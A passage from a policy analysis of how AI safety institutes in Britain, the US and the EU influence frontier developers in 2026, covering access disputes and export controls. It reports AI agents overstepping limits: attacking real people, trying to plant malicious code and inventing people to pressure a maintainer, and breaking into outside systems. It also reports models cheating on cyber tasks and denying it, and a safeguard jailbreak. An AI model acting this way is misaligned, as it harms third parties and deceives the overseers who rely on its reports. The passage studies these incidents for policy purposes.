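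Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when AISI published these results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research site in May, explains the decision. It says the main concern came from internal testing, which suggested that the model could turn software flaws into working attacks and link those attacks together. AISI may have shared early results that supported the decision, but Anthropic's public explanation relies on the company's own findings. AISI directed its advice at possible victims, urging them to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs.

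Much the same happened in December with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Two weeks after its release, AISI announced that both it and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. OpenAI may have had the results before release, but the public advice was for everyone else to adapt to the model.

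Sometimes the institutes find a problem with how a model behaves. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does little about this, because nobody has made a dangerous request, so the developer may have to change how it trains the model.

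Later that month, a more serious incident occurred during AISI's own tests. AISI was running seven models through hacking exercises on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

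The changes that followed were at AISI, which promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and better-designed tasks, because it had mistakenly led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its work by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's account of the incident says Anthropic and OpenAI were helping to investigate, but it lists no change by either company.

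AISI then studied why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. It recreated the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Sometimes it agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but accepted that the underlying failures were not limited to hacking and deserved study. In the reply quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic does not mention any change to the model.

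### What stopped releases and training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they would stop work even when it put them at some disadvantage. If the institutes affect the decisions that matter most to developers, the institutes' findings should be among the reasons for stopping.

OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra in August after the model triggered safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*), and released it in September. Also in August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it paused the training of its most capable models again. Press Trust of India traced that decision to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training, while Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites. On either account,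 OpenAI was reacting to an incident involving its own agents.

OpenAI restarted training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said publicly that the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, or at telling users what it had done. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that internal safety tests had prompted the decision. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time and competing hard with Anthropic for business customers, so the delay was probably expensive. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that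 exceeds its permissions and misreports its work.

AISI may have contributed to a pause at Anthropic. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later it said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI had discovered Mythos 5's attacks on real people two days before the July announcement, and AISI's tests may have been among those Anthropic halted. But Anthropic's own three incidents could explain the pause without AISI's involvement. If AISI did contribute, it did so through an accident during a test rather than by persuading Anthropic with a finding.

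None of these published explanations says that an institute's finding delayed or cancelled a release. It could still have happened, because many of AISI's findings stay private. A developer that postponed a model after a private warning might prefer to blame a technical problem, and the institute might not be free to correct that account. An institute's results could also have been part of what a company later called internal testing.

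### Effects beyond individual cases

Defenders of the institutes can reply that a list of fixes and delays leaves out most of their influence. AISI says it wants "to affect how AI is developed", a broader aim than fixing one product at a time. It could do this by improving developers' methods, publishing what it learns and training people who go on to work elsewhere.

Anthropic provides some support for this argument, crediting both institutes with testing its assumptions about how much evidence of a model's safety it needs, how to monitor a model after release, and how quickly to respond to problems. If Anthropic now applies higher standards to every model, the effect could be larger than that of any patch but would not be visible in any single release. Developers could also follow AISI's technical guidance without telling anyone. In October 2026, AISI published guidance on gaps in how companies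 test frontier models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

Even when a developer does what an institute recommends, the institute may not be the reason. In July, agents in AISI's tests attacked real people, and AISI then advised other testers to give agents internet access only when the testers could justify it. OpenAI later cut off internet access for the models it was training, which fits the advice. But OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents by then, and the company could have reached the same conclusion on its own.

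Institutes also plausibly influence developers through personal contact and staff moves, though this effect is even harder to measure. Company engineers who meet government testers every week learn how a skilled attacker thinks. Researchers who leave an institute for a developer take its methods with them, and AISI has hired many people from the industry, who bring ideas from their former employers.

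AISI's figures from December 2025 showed large differences in safeguards even among very recent models. Safeguards should become more alike over time if shared methods are spreading through the whole industry. Defenders of the institutes could answer that the differences would be larger without them, and that two years is a short time to change an industry's habits. They could also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have described their work with the institutes in the most detail, developed some of the defences that AISI credits for the progress. But a company that already takes safeguards seriously is also more likely to invite government testers and act on what they find.

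## What happens when a developer or its government refuses access?

An AI safety institute that cannot get a model before release can ask again, wait for the public release or complain to ministers. AISI has faced this several times since 2024, and the European Commission spent about five months trying to get a European agency access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Both eventually got models to test, though sometimes they got them late or got an older model than they wanted. No public account suggests that anyone forced a developer to provide access. In the earlier disputes, the developers seem to have decided for themselves whether to give access, but in 2026 the US government became involved too.

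Refusals appear to be unusual. The British government said in a written answer to Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The figure doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, and most of the disputes have been about whether testing happens before release.

### The promise made at Bletchley

Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four developers had yet to provide the early testing access agreed at Bletchley. The UK House of Commons science and technology committee raised this as a concern shortly before the July election, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, believed the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that he called on the next government to publicly name any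 developer that did not.

Naming a company puts pressure on it only if everyone knows what it promised. The statement from the testing session at Bletchley committed no company to handing over a model, so a developer that had not yet given access could say it was still discussing terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute blamed the voluntary approach itself, and in May 2024 called for statutory powers to replace it. It also called for the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators on how people use AI.

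Two of the most important developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, soon provided models for the joint British and American tests of autumn 2024. Britain had passed no law in the meantime to compel them, so persuasion or the companies' own interests must have been enough.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Time magazine reported that Google had shared the model with AISI only after the public release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model.

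Google's reply and Time's report can both be true. AISI examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too late for Google to fix any problems AISI found before customers started using the model. It is less clear whether that broke a promise, because under the Seoul text companies need only consider outside evaluation "as appropriate". Google also had some room to argue that an "experimental" preview was not yet a full release. That distinction matters little for safety, since people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

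AISI could not make Google delay a release, and the parliamentarians could only embarrass the company. Google did give AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before releasing it. The parliamentarians' letter may have encouraged this, but Google had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the British government.

In January 2026, an MP mentioned the Gemini 3 test in a parliamentary question and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. This discretion may help AISI keep companies' confidence. But it means that a developer can skip AISI's tests without the public hearing of it, so there may have been more refusals than the press has reported. It also means that ministers are not using the one sanction Greg Clark had proposed.

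### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk of cyber-attacks two days after AISI published its tests of the model. The EU did not have access comparable to AISI's. Farrell observed that Britain had technical expertise and speed but no enforcement power, and urged the EU to combine all three.

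The Commission tried to negotiate. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described "good exchanges" but said it was too early to speculate about access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, he avoided the question. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access. But the two sides may still have been discussing a request that the Commission had never formally made.

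Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not gained access to Mythos. Her office had still analysed the model's abilities from the outside and found them significant.

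OpenAI could present itself to European governments as the more helpful supplier by offering the kind of access that Anthropic had not agreed to give. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who was leading OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to the company's new cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. OpenAI also began contacting member states. Regnier welcomed a company "proactively offering" access and hoped that the talks with Anthropic would end the same way.

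The Commission wasn't entirely ready for the offer. Regnier could not say whether ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department would receive the model. When Politico asked what safeguards would keep it from falling into the wrong hands, he gave no details. A developer could reasonably want those answers before handing over a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

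Regnier also reminded Anthropic that the Commission's enforcement powers would begin in August, and said it would then make sure to receive access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic offered access to ENISA in late May, more than two months before those powers were due to begin. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the months of wrangling that followed over the type and extent of ENISA's access.

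In June the US government complicated the talks by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and to a related model, Fable 5 (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). It later lifted the order, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. Anthropic therefore bears most of the responsibility for the delay before its offer in May, but much less for the delay afterwards.

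On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, and ENISA would not receive it.

By then the Commission had held its new legal power to demand access for more than five weeks, but Regnier credited the result to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The prospect of enforcement may well have made Anthropic more willing to talk, but the EU still did not get the latest model, and it got no test until five months after AISI had published its own. In October an EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that the problem could arise again, according to The New Indian Express.

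The US government may sometimes help foreigners get access to a model as well as block it. Semafor noted in May that three Japanese banks had reportedly received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The report does not establish that the meeting led to the access. If it did, American diplomacy got three private banks more access than the Commission had gotten through its own talks with the company.

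### September 2026

AISI had much better access than ENISA until September. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had examined Mythos and Fable before their release, which very few other organisations had been able to do. But AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. The Financial Times, which first reported this, said that comparable American organisations did get access.

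When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK pre-release tests, the Financial Times called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Time's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests it was not the first. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision beyond saying in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

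Nationality alone cannot explain the refusal. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. By September, either Anthropic's own policy or what Washington wanted from it had changed.

In a letter that month to the Business and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI talked to its industry partners, including Anthropic, every day and still had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

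De Zoete also reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

This is a reasonable defence of AISI's work. Testers with limited time should concentrate on models that can do something new, and Mythos 5.1 was an update to a model AISI had already examined closely. But AISI did not choose to skip it. In the quoted passages, de Zoete describes Anthropic's restriction without objecting to it, and he does not claim that AISI could have insisted on access.

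The next refusal came from the US government. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover these launches. If so, AISI had already missed the chance to test the models before release, although it could still try the public versions.

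The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not give their own accounts.

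AISI's early access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with a settled policy. The US may have reviewed those models first, then let the companies share them in time for AISI to test them before launch. If so, the policy was already in place, and the difference in September was that AISI's turn came too late for it to test before launch. In a report carried by Business Standard, however, Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

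Either way, the White House was asking for a delay rather than a ban. But a delay can limit AISI's influence nearly as much, because a test that begins after the launch cannot change what the developer launches.

The companies may have been free to refuse the White House, but they had good reason not to, because the same administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users only three months earlier. AISI had only its usefulness and good relations to offer.

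The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for AISI in its regulation and safety. He met Donald Trump on the day of the three launches. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### How much access came back

British ministers played down the episode and never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. They negotiated over the following weeks, and on 12 October Kanishka Narayan said the government had been working with Washington and the AI companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the UN and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered leading developers.

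Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model is weak evidence that the request no longer applied. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said Britain had a long-standing relationship with the US built on trust. He was "very confident" that AISI "will be able to test the latest generation of models", according to The Indian Express. For the other models, this was a forecast, made alongside his warning about relying on someone else's technology.

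Later events largely support his confidence about OpenAI. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a version with its safeguards switched off, which AISI could not have tested without OpenAI's help. The results do not show whether AISI received the model before its release.

The evidence about Anthropic is more limited. On 23 October, the company and AISI published a joint investigation into Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during AISI's tests in July. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the test many times from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The two organisations were clearly still working together closely. But AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 since the summer, and the investigation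 doesn't show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Commentators disagreed about how much the September episode mattered. The Next Web said one withheld model might be an isolated decision, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before, and suggested watching the next launch. By that standard, September went badly because the White House request followed within weeks, but the autumn went better.

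Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the situation to get worse. He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety, because he thought AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If he is right, an American review does not fully replace a British one, even for Americans.

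McBride's two-year limit is a guess, and events since September fit Narayan's account at least as well as his. Access did resume, at least in part, but only after ministers had negotiated with the US government, which had not been necessary in 2024 or 2025. AISI could no longer rely on the developers' goodwill alone, as it had until then.

### What the developers say they would do

OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they would take a British warning seriously. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would treat such a warning as a top priority and could halt a model's training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, representing Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or one of the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both warned that they do not always control a model that another company hosts, according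 to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report.

The companies made these significant promises in public to a parliamentary committee, but each company would decide what counted as convincing. AISI would also need to have examined the model, and it could not have offered any evidence of its own about Mythos 5.1 in September.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work as invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It lists the lack of a legal power to get access among ten gaps in Britain's protections. The committee wanted a new regulator to enforce the rules and AISI to supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls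 for an AI Safety and Security*.

A British access law would have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when a company that does business in Britain was only late. It would have been less useful in September 2026. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. If Washington had turned its request into an order, a developer could have had to break one country's law to obey the other's.

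On 30 November, Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the government's new principles, which include checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles came from his own conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

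## Does the US testing centre hold any of Washington's power?

CAISI has no more power over developers than the other institutes do, but the Commerce Department, which it belongs to, has much more. In June 2026 the department used export law against Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. The department acted after Amazon's researchers, not CAISI's, had found a way around one model's safeguards. The evidence that CAISI's work affected how the episode ended is thin.

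### A small centre with voluntary agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under an executive order from President Biden. Its parent agency, NIST, develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

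The name change altered the centre's purpose more than its daily work. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role largely unchanged. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists new tasks including helping companies write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. CAISI was also to look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

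The centre signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the companies named in either round.

These agreements give CAISI good access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

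NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand what AI can do. It mentions no power to delay or block a release. OpenAI made this kind of voluntary improvement when it quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump created a second route to early access on 2 June 2026 by signing an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

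The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

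The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Less than a month after CAISI announced its expanded agreements on national-security testing, the president gave the NSA the decision about which models matter most. There is a good case for this, since the NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does. The order concerns only cyber abilities, so it does not affect CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks.

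Nobody outside government can say how much CAISI contributes in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it had not disclosed the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

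### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory permits, his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. According to the news site SOFX, Semafor reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the White House, and that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the government's export control chief, later declined to confirm or deny a press report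 about Jassy when a member of Congress asked him.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

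Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

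- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered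 every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew it for both models, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations.

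Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so it would probably not have built the classifier so quickly without the order. Sacks claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

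The events of June 2026 therefore fit well with the view that the US government can make a developer act within days but its testing centre cannot. Lutnick's letter took a model away from customers three days after launch, which CAISI's agreements have never done, as far as the public record shows.

The power he used has limits. Export controls restrict foreigners' access, so Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans if it had been able to tell which customers were American. A developer that builds reliable nationality checks could obey a similar order and keep its domestic business. The letter also didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, or its American staff from using the two it had withdrawn. And the legal theory is weak enough that a company might win in court, though few would want to go without their best product while they waited for a ruling.

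It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this and says every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

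### Did CAISI's findings reach Lutnick?

CAISI would not need power of its own if the people with power listened to it. It was well placed to advise Lutnick, because NIST is part of his department. The 2025 plans for the renamed centre also included work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

There is no sign that CAISI prompted the order. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It didn't name the US agency, which was most likely CAISI, given CAISI's agreement with the company. If CAISI did take part, nothing made public about its tests suggested that the order was coming.

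CAISI had some part in what followed. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment may have helped persuade Lutnick to lift the controls. His own public explanation, according to Fortune (2026), was that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

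The praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government because those safeguards were in place when Lutnick acted. If CAISI already thought highly of them on 12 June, he either overruled his own testers or did not ask them. If it reached that view afterwards, its testing may have shortened the ban. The only public account of CAISI's conclusions comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to report a favourable verdict.

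The best evidence that CAISI informs those in power is second-hand and concerns the end of the episode. No public account gives CAISI a role in the White House's September request to withhold new models from British testers.

### Power without published criteria

By sending a private letter to one company, officials can act within hours and avoid describing a weakness that attackers might use. But other developers cannot learn from the letter how to avoid the same treatment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

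They also make it hard to rule out favouritism. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers wondered whether the administration was singling the company out. A consistent rule would have covered competitors' models too if, as Anthropic says, they could do the same things. A published threshold would have let the administration support its claim that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, if that claim is correct.

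The uncertainty may even increase the government's influence. On 26 June, another developer announced that, at officials' request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners known to the government. According to Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, the developer called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best product has good reason to cooperate with a request, whatever the executive order says about permits. But if nobody has defined an acceptable risk, the developer has to guess what will satisfy officials, and that may not make the model safer.

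Mayer Brown and Anthropic have both suggested ways to make the rules clearer. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish an export control that applies to every developer. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a system would need someone to test whether models exceeded the limits, and a testing centre would be an obvious choice.

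### The accord, the task force and the FTC

The administration's next steps did not create that system. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The executives represented all five of the usual frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding", so the government cannot enforce it in court.

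The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, to commission independent outside assessments, and to set up board committees to receive the audits and ensure that the company fixed any problems. They also promised to work to ensure their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These commitments are useful if the companies keep them, but the reported terms give CAISI no role in checking, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

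Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

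The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they would be due around the start of February 2027. Its work includes standards, cybersecurity, biosecurity and a review of how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It could recommend a formal role for CAISI, or leave testing to the security agencies and private auditors.

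Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, already has power over the developers. It enforces consumer protection and competition law, and it can demand documents and take companies to court. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The FTC could use CAISI's expertise to judge whether a company had misled customers about its safeguards, but there is no public report that it has asked CAISI for help.

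CAISI was struggling by November. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the renamed centre, which still receives only $10 million a year, had no permanent director. The government had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, so NIST's head was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

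Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings or lead it to soften them for the industry's benefit. Others think getting closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Reporting to the White House could also give CAISI a faster route to the people who can act on a warning, a route it may have lacked in June. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether those people act on its findings.

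## What can the EU AI Office order a developer to do?

The EU AI Office can order a frontier developer to hand over documents, open a model to testing, reduce a serious risk and take a model off the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No AI safety institute has powers like these. But the office cannot make a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, and lawyers dispute whether it can act on a model that the developer is still testing.

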